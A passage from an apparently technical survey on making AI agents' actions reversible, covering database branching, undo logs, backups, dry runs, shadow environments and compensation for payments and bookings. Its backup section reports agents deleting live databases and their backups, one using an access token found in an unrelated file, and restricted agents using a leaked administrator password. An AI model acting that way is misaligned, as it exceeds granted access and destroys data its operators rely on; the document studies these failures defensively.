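Some commands also end a transaction early. In the tests by Kaya and colleagues, PostgreSQL and SQLite restored a table that a script had dropped inside a transaction. MySQL and MariaDB couldn't, because they commit automatically before a change to the database's structure. If the agent changed the discounts and then added a column in the same transaction, MySQL would make the wrong discounts permanent.

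Restoring a sandbox can break its database connections. When a connection breaks, the database rolls back the whole transaction, so the agent could lose database work that it did before the checkpoint and still wants.

An agent can undo part of a transaction by setting savepoints, which mark places inside it, and returning to one. This discards everything after that savepoint, so the agent can't keep two alternatives side by side. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand et al., 2026) tested savepoints and several branching systems on five workloads modelled on agents. Savepoints were the fastest to create but supported only the two workloads in which the agent discards each attempt before starting the next.

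### Working on a branch

A branch is a separate, writable version of the whole database that shares its unchanged data with the original. The agent can work on a branch for hours, using many short transactions, without locking any live rows. In the example, the harness creates a branch at 9:59 and the agent runs its wrong update there. When the owner notices the mistake at 10:10, the harness deletes the branch. The address correction and the order remain because they went to the live database.

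Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL, builds its branches on the write-ahead log, an ordered record of every change from which Neon can rebuild any page of data. To create a branch, Neon marks a position in the log. The branch and the original share everything before that position and keep separate logs afterwards. According to Neon's *The building blocks*, each branch also gets its own computing resources, so a slow query on the branch doesn't take processor time from the live database.

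Neon charges $0.35 per GB-month for storage. It bills a branch for its changes or the full size of its data, whichever is smaller. 10 MB of changes would cost less than a cent a month, though Neon charges separately for the branch's compute. Databricks bills branches in Lakebase, its own hosted PostgreSQL, the same way if they have an expiry date. But it bills a permanent branch of a 100 GB database as another 100 GB, so a harness should set an expiry date when it creates a branch.

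Dolt, a database with version control modelled on Git, stores its data as a tree of chunks and names each chunk by a hash of its contents. A branch is a pointer to the top of a tree. When an agent changes a row, Dolt writes new copies of the chunk that holds it and of the chunks above it, and reuses all the others. If two branches have the same hash for part of the tree, their data there is identical, so Dolt can skip that part when comparing them.

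Dolt can also merge a branch back into the original. Neon can't, so if the agent's work on a Neon branch turns out to be right, the harness has to run the same statements again on the live database.

Ang and colleagues, who work at Columbia University and didn't build any of the systems they tested, gave each one two hours per workload. No system finished all five:

| Workload | Neon | Dolt |
| --- | --- | --- |
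| Software development | 25 of 100 steps | Finished |
| Reproducing a failure | Finished | Finished |
| Data cleaning | 26 of 200 steps | Finished |
| Tree search | 33 of 1,000 steps | 170 of 1,000 steps |
| Simulation | 348 of 1,000 steps | Unknown |

Neon took about 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, mainly because Neon starts a new computing instance for each branch. Its hosted service also allowed only 20 live branches. But Dolt's reads became up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. The comparison isn't quite even, because Dolt was self-hosted and Neon's times include network delays.

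These limits matter for searches with hundreds of branches, but an agent that makes one branch per task is less likely to reach them. When only one branch was in use, having more branches didn't slow its reads on either system.

PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database without a special service if the file system supports copy-on-write. But no one can stay connected to the original during cloning, so this method can't be used for a busy shop's database.

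### Merging a branch with other users' changes

Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Git4Data*, measured branching and merging with a change of the same size as the wrong discount update. They added Git-style commands to MatrixOne, a database made by the company where most of them work. The test used a 100 GB table and compared the new commands with ordinary SQL:

| Operation | Git4Data | Ordinary SQL |
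| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the table | 0.20 s and 314 KB | 114.6 s and 34 GB |
| Find the differences after 10,000 row updates | 0.38 s | 418 s |
| Merge them into the original | 0.97 s | 413 s |

These times are for a table with a primary key, a value such as a customer number that identifies each row. On a table without a primary key, Git4Data took more than 22 seconds to find the differences and about as long to merge them.

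Suppose the discounts were right after all, and the harness merges the branch at 10:10. The agent and the customer have both changed her row. Git4Data compares whole rows, so it reports a conflict even though one change is to the discount and the other to the address. Gou and colleagues offer three settings:

- FAIL stops the merge.
- SKIP keeps the live row, so the customer has her new address but no discount.
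- ACCEPT keeps the branch's row, so she has the discount but her old address.

None of these options gives her both. FAIL is the safest choice. The harness or a person can then apply the discount to the conflicting rows separately. The new order merges without conflict because the agent didn't change it.

A task may change files and a search index along with the database. If the harness merges these changes one store at a time, other users can briefly see a report in one store that is missing from another. *Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 agents that published reports to a shared set of files, a database and a search index. With separate merges, only 10 of the 32 runs finished without exposing a half-merged report. The Chronos system hides the changes until all the stores have saved them, then makes them visible together. It exposed no partial merges and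 took 378 seconds, compared with 6,876 seconds when the agents worked one at a time.

Chronos adds branching to existing databases by labelling each version of a row with the branches that can see it, and adding a matching condition to every query. In tests on PostgreSQL, Chronos lowered throughput for normal work by 15% to 43%. Every program that uses the data also has to go through Chronos, because a direct query would return rows from all the branches.

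### Logging the old row values

A log of old values doesn't need a database that supports branches, and it can undo changes to live data. In PLANARIAN, the agent's database requests go through a proxy that turns each change into several steps. For the discount update, the proxy:

1. opens a transaction and saves the rows that the update is about to change.
2. runs the update.
3. records the keys of the rows that the update affected.
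4. commits the transaction and adds the reverse change to an undo log.

The saved rows and the update are in the same transaction, so the database keeps both or neither. The transaction ends before the model receives the result, so the locks last only for the request.

The proxy uses the saved rows to restore old values and deleted rows, and the recorded keys to delete rows that the agent added. Each checkpoint stores its position in the sequence of requests, and a rollback reverses every request after that position, starting with the latest. The order matters if the agent changes the same row twice. Suppose it raises a discount from 0% to 10% and then to 20%. The log holds 0% for the first change and 10% for the second. Restoring 10% and then 0% returns the discount to its original value, but the opposite order would leave it at 10%.

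To roll back to a checkpoint, PLANARIAN stops the sandbox, then reverses the database changes and restores the files. It restores the running programs last so that they can't change anything before the database and files are restored.

Guo and colleagues tested this method on the 50 database tasks mentioned earlier, which come from the BIRD-Interact benchmark and took 3% longer with PLANARIAN. The tests included rolling back both the sandbox and a PostgreSQL database. The proxy's extra SQL made each request take 1.3 times as long, but this accounted for only a small part of the added time.

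The factor of 1.3 could be too low for the discount update. The proxy would have to save 10,000 complete rows before changing them, which may take about as long as the update itself.

PLANARIAN rejects any request it can't reverse, before the database runs it. The prototype supports only the SQL operations its authors wrote reversal rules for. It also can't undo changes that bypass the proxy. In one experiment, Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in a database table, and agents with restricted permissions used it in 24 of 4,032 trials. The sandbox's network settings should therefore block every route to the database except the proxy.

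The strictest condition is that no other user may access the same data. If the proxy saves the customer's row at 10:00, she then corrects her address, and the proxy restores the whole row at 10:10, her correction is lost without warning. PLANARIAN in its current form therefore suits a database that only one agent uses, not the shop's live customer table.

An engineer could loosen this condition by logging only the discount column's old value and the value the agent wrote. A rollback would then restore the old discount only where the agent's value is still in place, and list the other rows for a person to check. This would preserve the new address. It wouldn't undo what other programs had already done with the wrong discount, such as charging the new order at the lower price.

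Forks raise the same problem, because two copies of an agent would be changing one database. If the database can't branch, PLANARIAN doesn't let a forked sandbox use the proxy. A tree search that writes to a database therefore needs one that supports branching.

### Restoring to a point in time

Point-in-time recovery can undo the update even if the agent used no transaction, branch or proxy. It works as follows:

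1. The operator makes a full backup, for example every night.
2. The database continuously copies its change log to separate storage.
3. After a mistake, the operator restores the latest backup from before it.
4. The database replays the log and stops just before 10:00.

At 500 MB per second, copying a 50 GB backup takes 100 seconds. Replaying the log adds to that time, and takes longer the more the database has changed since the backup.

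Kaya and colleagues tried this on the four databases in their scripted tests. Without preparation, 68 of 80 mistakes permanently destroyed protected data, but none did when there was a backup and a change log. One mistake still had a lasting effect on MySQL and MariaDB, where the restore did not remove an administrator account that the script had created. The backup covered only the application's data, so an operator also needs to check the list of accounts.

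In the tests, nobody else wrote to the databases between the backup and the mistake, so the results don't show what a restore does to other people's work. In the web shop, returning the live database to 9:59 would erase the address correction and the order. The shop might already have taken payment for that order, which would no longer be on record.

A better approach is to restore the backup to a second database and copy only the old discounts back to the live one. This keeps both the order and the new address. Branches make this faster because they don't require loading a full backup. Databricks lets users create a branch from any point in the original database's history, and Neon lets them do the same within the period for which it keeps the change log.

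That period is often short. Neon keeps six hours of history on its free plan (*Which managed Postgres providers include point-in-time recovery*). Its Scale plan keeps one day by default, and users can extend this to 30 days (*History window*). If the shop's owner noticed the discounts two days later, the one-day default would be too short. A longer period costs fairly little, at $0.20 per GB-month. If the shop produces 2 GB of log a day, keeping a week of it costs $2.80 a month.

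Backups are useful only if the agent can't delete them. Kaya and colleagues describe two incidents from 2026 in which an agent deleted a live database and its backups. At DataTalks.Club, an agent working on a server migration deleted the database and its automatic snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a copy that AWS support held internally. At PocketOS, an agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume holding the database and its backups, but the hosting provider had its own copy.

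An agent can also delete a backup because its instructions seem to call for it. In one test with live agents, which used small open-weight models, the task was to remove everything except the tables on a list, and the list left out a backup copy of the orders. The agents destroyed protected data in 81% to 83% of runs on PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite, usually by deleting the backup. A copy in the same database is therefore poor protection, and the operator should keep backups under a separate account whose credentials the agent can't read.

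## Trying an action first in a copy or a dry run

A database branch lets an agent test an update before applying it to live data. Engineers can test other actions in three ways, which differ in how much of the action runs.

| Practice | What runs | What it can't check | Time it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry run | The tool's checks, without the action | Whether the action works once it starts | One extra request or plan |
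| Trial in a shadow environment | The action in a copy, then again in the real system | Anything that differs between the two | Creating the copy, the extra run and the check |
| Branch and commit | The action once, in a fork whose changes go into the original if it passes | Effects outside the branch | Creating the branch, the check and the commit |

Branch and commit needs no second run, because the tested result becomes the real one. But it works only for state that the system can fork, such as files. Changes to cloud servers or network settings usually need a dry run or a shadow environment.

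### What a Terraform plan checks

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, manages cloud infrastructure from configuration files that describe which servers, databases and network rules should exist. Its dry run produces a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform does three things:

1. It reads the current state of the objects that already exist.
2. It compares them with the configuration.
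3. It lists the changes that would make them match.

Suppose an agent renames the web shop's database in the Terraform configuration, and the plan lists the old database for deletion. Terraform can print plans in a machine-readable form, so the harness could reject any plan that deletes a database without calling the model.

By default, Terraform works on up to ten objects at once. If the shop had 200 objects and each took a second to read, a plan would take about 20 seconds. Terraform has an option to skip the reads, which makes plans faster, but it then ignores changes made outside Terraform, so the plan could be wrong.

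Terraform doesn't send changes to the cloud provider while planning, so a plan can pass even if the provider will later refuse the change, for example because the account has reached a limit. A plan also can't show values that don't exist yet, such as IP addresses, which it lists as "known after apply" (phoenixNAP, *terraform plan Command*).

A plan can also fail when the configuration is correct. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) ran 186 configuration-writing tasks through Terraform. Four tasks failed at the planning stage with all the single-attempt methods because the configuration referred to a zip file that the test setup didn't contain. An agent that trusted this error might rewrite a correct configuration.

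### What a Kubernetes dry run checks

Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines. Its dry run goes further than Terraform's because the live server processes the request. Kubernetes' *API Overview* explains that the server fills in default values, validates the request, merges it with any existing object, and runs admission controllers, which can change or reject it. The server then returns the resulting object without storing it. This takes about as long as one ordinary request.

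However, a server-side dry run starts no containers and contacts no external systems, according to *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, a guide to Knative, an add-on for running web services. So if an agent mistypes the name of a container image, the dry run can pass and the real deployment can still fail.

Kubernetes handles each object separately and has no transaction that covers several, so a change to five objects could pass five dry runs and still stop halfway when applied. If the second object depends on the first, its dry run may also fail even though the real change would work, because the first dry run stored nothing.

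A Kubernetes dry run also requires the same permissions as the real request, so an operator can't use those permissions to let an agent test a change without letting it make the change. One workaround is to keep the credentials in a proxy that forwards only dry runs until someone approves the change.

### Running the whole action in a copy

A trial in a copy can find errors that earlier checks miss. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) had six language models write templates for Amazon's cloud and then deployed them in a separate test account. Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed to deploy. The most common error, a missing value, appeared only during deployment.

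When the models could retry after seeing error messages, their average success rate rose from about 25% on the first attempt to about 75% within 15 attempts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes. The study also compared deployment with syntax checks, not with a dry run against a live account. Such a dry run would have caught some of the errors.

A system built for forking can copy a sandbox in milliseconds, but a new environment often has to start from scratch, which takes much longer. Across 1,750 agent trials, *AOS-Bench* (2026) measured a median of 201 seconds to set up the environment and 33 seconds to check the result, though one check in ten took more than 793 seconds.

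*BOXBOX* (2026), which studies agents that make programs run faster, checks their work in a shadow environment. Each time an agent submits a program, a judge snapshots the agent's container, starts a shadow container from the snapshot and runs the tests there. The agent's container stays paused until the judge has removed the shadow container. The whole check therefore counts as exposed delay, but the agent can't change its files during it. The tests and expected answers exist only in the shadow container, so the agent can't read or tamper with them.

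### An infrastructure change tried first in a copy

Suppose the agent wants to move the web shop to a larger server and change its firewall rules. We can use the AOS-Bench figures to estimate how long it would take to create and check a copy of the shop, although a real shop could take longer.

| Step | Time | Where the number comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan the change against the live system | 20 s | Assumed |
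| Create the copy | 201 s | Median in AOS-Bench |
| Make the change in the copy | 120 s | Assumed |
| Check the result | 33 s | Median in AOS-Bench |
| Two model replies, to read the plan and the test results | 6 s | Median for Claude Code |
| Plan again just before the real change | 20 s | Assumed |
| Total added | 400 s | |

The real change takes another 120 seconds, so the rehearsal makes the job more than four times as long. If creating and checking the copy took their 90th-percentile times in AOS-Bench, the rehearsal would add about 22 minutes.

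If the copy costs $0.50 an hour and takes 60 seconds to remove (both assumed), each trial adds about 6 cents to the infrastructure bill. Keeping the copy running all month would save the 201 seconds of setup each time, but it would cost $365, or 61 cents per change at 20 changes a day (assumed). The harness could also start the copy at the beginning of the task, while the agent is still writing the change. *SpecBox* (2026) proposes a shorter head start for ordinary sandboxes, starting the one the agent will probably need while the model is still replying. A three-second reply would overlap with only three seconds of a 201-second setup.

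The rehearsal is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the change fails, q is the share of failures the rehearsal catches, L is the time lost to each failure and C is the time the rehearsal adds. If a failure takes an hour to repair and the rehearsal catches three quarters of failures (both assumed), it saves time when p is above about 15%. If a second of downtime does ten times as much harm as a second of agent delay (assumed), the threshold falls to 1.5%.

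Reading a plan takes 23 seconds, including one model reply. Assuming it catches a quarter of failures, it saves time when p is above about 2.6%, even without giving extra weight to downtime. It therefore makes sense to read a plan for every change and test only the risky ones in a full copy.

### What the copy lacks

Testing on a copy with little data can miss serious mistakes. A new rule that every customer must have a postcode may work on ten test customers but fail on the shop's 10,000 real ones, some of whom left the field empty. A branch of the live database solves this problem with little extra storage, but it contains real customers' details, so it needs the same protection as the live database.

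The copy may also have different permissions and limits. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, the test account had default limits and no existing resources. This kept the trials from affecting each other, but the trials couldn't show whether a live account had used up its quota. The operator can copy the live account's permissions and limits to the test account, but someone then has to keep them up to date. A Kubernetes dry run in the live system is a quick additional check that applies the real permissions and quotas.

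Load is harder to reproduce in a copy. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) tested banking software on an emulated version of Amazon's cloud. The emulator copied the interfaces of Amazon's services but not their delays or limits on request rates. Everything ran on one machine, so there were no real network delays either. An agent that tested the web shop this way could miss slowdowns that customers would experience.

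Replaying recorded activity brings the copy closer to real conditions. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) does this for agents that repair failing online services. In its sandbox, simple stand-ins for the live services replay the last five minutes of measurements. The sandbox applies the proposed repair to one stand-in and tracks the effects on the others for 60 simulated seconds. The researchers chose these lengths to balance accuracy against the time the simulation takes. In the web shop, replaying five minutes of customer traffic at its original speed would increase the added delay from 400 to 700 seconds. Even then, the trial would miss a fault that takes an hour to appear, such as a slow memory leak.

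### When the real system changes after the trial

A trial run tests an action against the system as it was when the trial started. If a person has to approve the action, hours may pass before it runs, and someone else may have changed the same servers by then.

Terraform can save a plan to a file and later carry out exactly the changes in it, so the agent can't alter them after approval. The file may contain passwords in readable form, so the operator has to protect it. HashiCorp's *modes and options* adds that its hosted service discards a saved plan if Terraform's record of the infrastructure changes before someone confirms the plan. That check may miss changes people make directly on the provider's website, because Terraform doesn't record them until it next reads the live objects. Running a new plan just before applying the changes would show them, but would take another 20 seconds in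 the example.

Kubernetes gives every stored object a version label. An agent can send this label with its update, and the server will reject the update if the object has changed since the agent read it. This check adds almost no time unless there is a conflict, and then the agent has to read the object again and retry. It may need several attempts if other programs update the object constantly.

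Changes that could each pass a trial on their own can still do harm together when an agent retries a failed request. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same virtual machine. Agent A is trying to delete it permanently, while agent B is trying to delete it and create a replacement. If B deletes it first, A's request fails, but A keeps retrying and deletes the replacement once B has created it.

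CloudWeaver, a proposed system, plans each change from a snapshot without locking anything. Just before the change runs, it checks the plan against the current state, locks the affected resources and reserves any capacity the change needs. Other agents wait only if their changes conflict. CloudWeaver is still in development, with only preliminary results, so the delay it would add in practice is uncertain.

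### When a trial reaches live services

A copy of a web shop may include the live payment key and customers' email addresses. If the agent places a test order in the copy, the copy could charge a real card and send a real receipt, and deleting the copy afterwards would not undo either.

The simplest safeguard is to block the copy's network access except to approved test services and replace live credentials with test ones. This adds little time to each trial, but someone has to set up the test accounts. Any part of the shop that needs a blocked service will fail in the copy, and the failure may look like a fault in the agent's change.

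A stand-in for the blocked service avoids some of these false alarms. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses a language model to imitate a service and tests the imitation at two levels. The easier test requires each reply to have the right status code and structure. The stricter test also requires the right values, such as a correctly converted amount of money. For the web shop, a stand-in that passes only the easier test could show that the checkout page loads, but not that the total is correct. This kind of stand-in also adds model calls to every trial.

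Even a dry run can affect outside systems if it triggers other programs. Kubernetes refuses a dry run if the request would trigger an admission controller that may have side effects. For controllers that operators add themselves, it relies on a declaration of side effects in the configuration, so a dry run could still change something if that declaration is wrong.

### BranchFS and the first branch to commit

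An agent with three ideas for fixing a bug can try each in its own branch. Wang and Zheng built BranchFS for this pattern:

1. BranchFS makes the original files read-only and creates three branches.
2. Each attempt edits its own branch and runs the tests there.
3. The first attempt to pass commits its branch. BranchFS applies the deletions to the original, and then copies the changed files into it.
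4. BranchFS invalidates the other two branches, even if they would have passed a moment later.

The first commit wins because the other branches started from files that are now out of date, and committing one of them could silently overwrite part of the first fix. This rule avoids merge conflicts, but it discards any useful work in the other branches and selects the fastest fix that passes, which may not be the best. BranchFS's accompanying software library can instead let every attempt finish and commit the one with the highest score.

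BranchFS took 0.3 milliseconds to commit 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds to commit 1 MB, and less than a millisecond to discard a branch of either size. It copies whole files, so committing a one-line edit to a large file takes longer than the 0.3 milliseconds measured for 1 KB. In Wang and Zheng's test, writing a 50 MB file was slightly faster than on the ordinary file system, but only because BranchFS ignored requests to force the data onto the disk. The slow software builds that Zhong and colleagues measured are a better guide to daily use.

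The attempts use far more resources than the file operations. Three branches need up to three times as many model calls and test runs as one. If we assume each attempt has an independent 50% chance of passing, three branches raise the chance that at least one passes to 87.5%.

BranchFS isolates only files, so a program in a losing branch can still send a message or change a remote database. The program can also reach real files through symbolic links to absolute paths outside the branch. Wang and Zheng also propose an addition to Linux that would reliably stop the losing branches' programs, but they haven't built it yet.

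### Running a guess while the model is thinking

A branch can also save time if the harness guesses the agent's next action and starts it early. In the test by Wu and colleagues described earlier, Crab ran each guess in a forked sandbox while the main model was still working, which cut the median SWE-bench task time from 224.1 to 206.5 seconds. The guesses came from a simulated draft model that replied ten times as fast as the main model, and about half of them were right.

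Wrong guesses delayed the agent by a median of 2.2 seconds per task, which the 206.5 seconds already include. Forking added less work because Crab could reuse the previous fork for 58% of fork requests, as the sandbox hadn't changed since that fork.

This method can save at most the time tools take, because the main model still has to reply in every turn. Tools took 0.4 seconds of Claude Code's median turn, so even perfect guesses would shorten that turn by only about 11%. Agents that run long builds or tests could save more time.

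Tests on recorded runs can overstate the benefit. *LEAP* (2026), which trains draft models to propose agents' actions, compared speed-ups predicted partly from recorded runs with measured ones. For one group of models, the predictions were close on two of three benchmarks, but on the third, TaskBench, the predicted speed-up was 1.56 times and the measured one was 1.37 times. Based on replay, 73% of first guesses should have been right, but only 66% were right in live runs, because the agent departed from the recorded sequence of actions.

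An operator can measure how accurate the guesses are on live work before relying on them. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) recommends a "shadow mode", which runs the guesses alongside the normal steps but keeps only the normal results. By default, this lasts for at least 100 trials of each link between two steps. During this period, the operator pays for the extra work without saving any time.

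Speculation is safe only for actions whose effects stay inside the fork. The harness can speculatively read files, run tests or build software, but it should wait for the main model before contacting an outside service.

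## Reversing actions in outside services, and actions that cannot be reversed

Restoring the sandbox doesn't undo an action that has already reached an airline, a bank or someone's inbox. Suppose the owner of the web shop asks the agent to arrange a visit to a trade fair. The agent adds an entry to the owner's calendar, books a refundable flight and a hotel that charges for cancellation, pays the entry fee by card, publishes a price list for visitors, and emails the organisers. The sandbox then crashes, and the harness restores a checkpoint from before the first of these actions. All six effects remain, but the agent has no record of them, so it may book and pay again.

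### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Many payment services protect callers against accidental repeat charges by having them attach an identifier to each request. If the service receives the same identifier twice, it returns the first result without charging again. But an agent restored from a checkpoint may generate a new identifier when it calls the model again, and the service then charges a second time.

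Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with Claude Code, running on Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that recognised duplicates by their identifiers. The agent repeated the payment in all 10 runs that included a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one.

The test was small, but users have described similar problems with real services. Zheng and colleagues collected problem reports for 12 agent frameworks and found that none of the frameworks guarantees a tool call takes effect only once. Users of n8n, an automation tool, reported that cards were charged again after a retry, which a refund can correct. Users of the framework CrewAI reported that runs started twice and emails went out again, and a sent email cannot be withdrawn.

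An engineer can't assume that the framework handles this. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five frameworks continue after an interruption, and no two behaved alike:

- CrewAI's documentation says that a restored run doesn't repeat completed work. In the test, it repeated completed steps that had outside effects.
- LangGraph kept its finished work after a planned pause but repeated some of it after a real crash.
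- LlamaIndex Workflows may run the beginning of a step again, and its documentation tells developers to make that part safe to repeat.

A developer who moves an agent from one framework to another could therefore cause double payments without seeing an error. Khan hasn't yet published the test code, so the results still need an independent check.

### Making a repeat harmless

The simplest remedy is for the harness to create the identifier instead of the model. It should build the identifier from something that stays the same after a restore, such as the task number and the purpose of the payment. The harness also needs a log of outside actions, stored where a restore can't reach it:

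1. Before the call, the harness writes the identifier and the request to the log.
2. It sends the request.
3. It adds the service's reply to the log.
4. If the restored agent asks for the same action, the harness returns the logged reply without contacting the service.

The log needs very little storage. If each entry takes 1 KB and the agents perform 10,000 outside actions a day (both assumed), a month of entries is about 300 MB and costs 2.4 cents a month to store at $0.08 per GB-month. Each action must also wait for a small write to the log before it starts. Most of the cost is engineering, because someone has to find out which tools need the log and how each service accepts identifiers.

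A crash between steps 2 and 3 leaves a request in the log with no reply, so the harness can't determine from the log whether the payment went through. If the service recognises identifiers, the harness can safely send the same request again. Otherwise it has to look up the payment at the service or ask a person.

After a restore, the harness also has to tell whether a request repeats an earlier one or reflects a new decision. After a crash, a second request for a flight is probably a repeat. But if the owner rolled back to choose a different flight, returning the old confirmation would be wrong. Zheng and colleagues suggest having a second language model compare the new request with the logged one. The agent would get the old reply if only the identifier or the time differed, but if the recipient differed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch. They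 haven't built this, so nobody knows how often the comparison would be wrong or how much compute and time it would take. The harness can settle many cases without a model if it records why each restore happened.

### What it takes to undo an action

*Can You Undo It?* sorts agents' actions into five classes:

- R0: the action changes nothing outside the agent.
- R1: the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.
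- R2: a further action leads to an acceptable result at a known and limited cost.
- R3: recovery requires a person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort.
- R4: nothing can recall the effect or make up for it.

To choose a class, an engineer needs to know whether a reversing action exists, who has the authority to use it, what it costs and how long it remains available. With typical terms, the six actions for the trade fair would come out like this:

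| Action | What reverses it | Who can do it | Price | Time limit | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private calendar entry | Deleting it | The agent | None | None | R1 |
| Refundable flight | Cancelling | The agent | None | The fare's deadline | R2 |
| Hotel | Cancelling | The agent | The cancellation fee | The hotel's deadline | R2 |
| Card payment for entry | A refund | The organisers | Depends on their terms | Depends on their terms | R3 |
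| Published price list | Nothing | Nobody | – | – | R4 |
| Email | Nothing | Nobody | – | – | R4 |

The flight isn't in R1 even though the refund is complete, because the airline has already acted on the booking. If the owner cancels and then wants the seat back, someone else may have taken it.

Whether the agent can reverse a card payment depends on who has the authority to return the money. If the web shop charges a customer by mistake, its agent can issue the refund, so the payment is R2. If the agent pays somebody else, only the recipient can send the money back.

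An action's class can also change over time. Once the deadline for the flight has passed, the agent may have to ask the airline for an exception, which would be R3, or lose the fare. The harness should therefore record the deadline with each booking and ask the owner to confirm the trip before then.

Undoing even an R1 action can erase later work, such as notes the owner has added to the calendar entry. In the study's tests with text files, restoring a saved copy always erased later edits, while a method that compared three versions of the file kept them if they were in a different paragraph.

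The classes are judgements that people will disagree about. The study used an AI system to help draft ratings for 536 tools. One author then reviewed 148 of the ratings, also with AI help. He agreed with only 75 and gave 67 tools a higher class. The ratings are a useful starting point, but operators should check them against the services their agents use.

### Why disclosed information cannot be recalled

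If the agent deletes the price list, visitors still have the copies they downloaded. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't help, because it resets only the agent's machine and other people still know what was disclosed. *Can You Undo It?* therefore puts any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Operators can't lower the class of a disclosure by adding a backup, as they can for other actions.

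Leaked credentials are a partial exception, because the operator can replace an access key that the agent has published, though someone may already have used it. The operator cannot replace a customer's home address or medical history.

Actions that look like reading can also disclose information. When an agent opens a web page, the address it requests may contain data it read earlier, and the website's owner can see that address. Once an agent has read data in a session, the study's software therefore assigns R4 to any call in that session that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

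### Compensating for completed actions

For R2 actions, the harness can use compensation. Database researchers formalised this idea in 1987 as the "saga", which divides a long job into short transactions, each with an action that counteracts it. If a later step fails, the system runs the counteracting actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest. No data has to stay locked for the whole job, but other people can see and use the intermediate results before the system reverses them.

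Sagas suit jobs whose steps a programmer knows in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the program has to work out what to reverse from what actually happened. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe an add-on for agent frameworks that does this:

1. RAC writes each tool call to a log and marks it as pending.
2. It runs the call. If the call succeeds, RAC logs the result and marks the call as completed.
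3. If the call fails and the fault looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
4. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
5. If that fails too, RAC goes through the log in reverse order. For each completed call, it finds the counteracting tool, takes the details it needs from the log, such as a booking reference, and runs it.
6. It adds a report of what happened to the conversation, so the agent can decide what to do next.

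RAC can find the counteracting tool in the developer's settings or in the tool's own description. If neither names one, it asks a language model. If a counteracting call fails, RAC stops and reports the error to the user.

RAC reverses everything in the log, which can be expensive. If the agent can't find a rental car for the trade fair, RAC would also cancel the flight and the hotel, and the owner would pay the hotel's cancellation fee.

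### What compensation costs in time and tokens

Perera and colleagues first measured RAC on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The plain agent was a standard LangGraph agent.

| Type of task | Plain agent | Agent with RAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 90% success, 28 s, 49,000 tokens | 100%, 22 s, 66,000 tokens |
| Airline | 82% success, 52 s, 48,000 tokens | 97%, 50 s, 77,000 tokens |
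| Telecoms | 45% success, 16 s, 49,000 tokens | 99%, 58 s, 176,000 tokens |

RAC used 35% more tokens on retail tasks and 60% more on airline tasks, but took no longer. At GPT-6 Sol's input price of $2 per million tokens, the extra tokens would cost 3 to 6 cents per task, more than the sandbox cost in the earlier example. The telecoms figures are hard to compare because the plain agent often gave up early.

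Two more tasks included failures not described in the instructions. In one, machines broke down temporarily while the agent was scheduling jobs on them. In the other, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. Perera and colleagues ran each task three times and compared RAC with SagaLLM, a 2025 system that has a language model write a complete plan with a counteracting action for each step.

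| Method | Temporary breakdowns | Third booking fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain agent | 0 of 3, 11 s, 1,000 tokens | 0 of 3, 18 s |
| Agent with instructions on recovery | 3 of 3, 59 s, 17,000 tokens | 0 of 3, 17 s |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3, 532 s, 71,000 tokens | 1 of 3, 173 s, 95,000 tokens |
| RAC | 3 of 3, 18 s, 9,000 tokens | 2 of 3, 74 s, 189,000 tokens |

According to the paper's summary, RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better in time and tokens than earlier recovery methods on complex problems. That fits the results on the first task, but retrying is enough to solve that task. The booking task tests compensation much more directly. On that task, RAC used twice as many tokens as SagaLLM and still failed once. The results also list about 15 compensations per run for RAC, when two would have been enough. With real bookings, each unnecessary cancellation could incur a fee. With the more advanced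 GPT-5.4, every method, including RAC, failed all three runs of the booking task.

The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain because its published code didn't run until Perera and colleagues repaired it. Still, in their test of a task with a permanent breakdown and no token limit, SagaLLM planned the job ten times, used 5 million tokens and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. A harness should therefore limit the number of compensations as well as retries.

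### When no counteracting call is known

If RAC can't find a counteracting tool, it treats the original call as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text. No command reverses printing, and an error after every print command would make the system unusable.

The assumption fails for the actions that matter most. If the agent emails the organisers and RAC then reverses the trip, RAC finds no way to unsend the email, so it treats the email as harmless. It cancels the flight and hotel and reports a successful rollback, but the organisers still expect a visitor.

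The tool ratings in *Can You Undo It?* give a rough idea of how often this would happen. The paper rates 333 of 536 tools as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. If neither group has a counteracting tool, RAC's assumption would be wrong for 26% of these 448 tools. The real error rate depends on which tools an agent uses most, and the ratings are only drafts.

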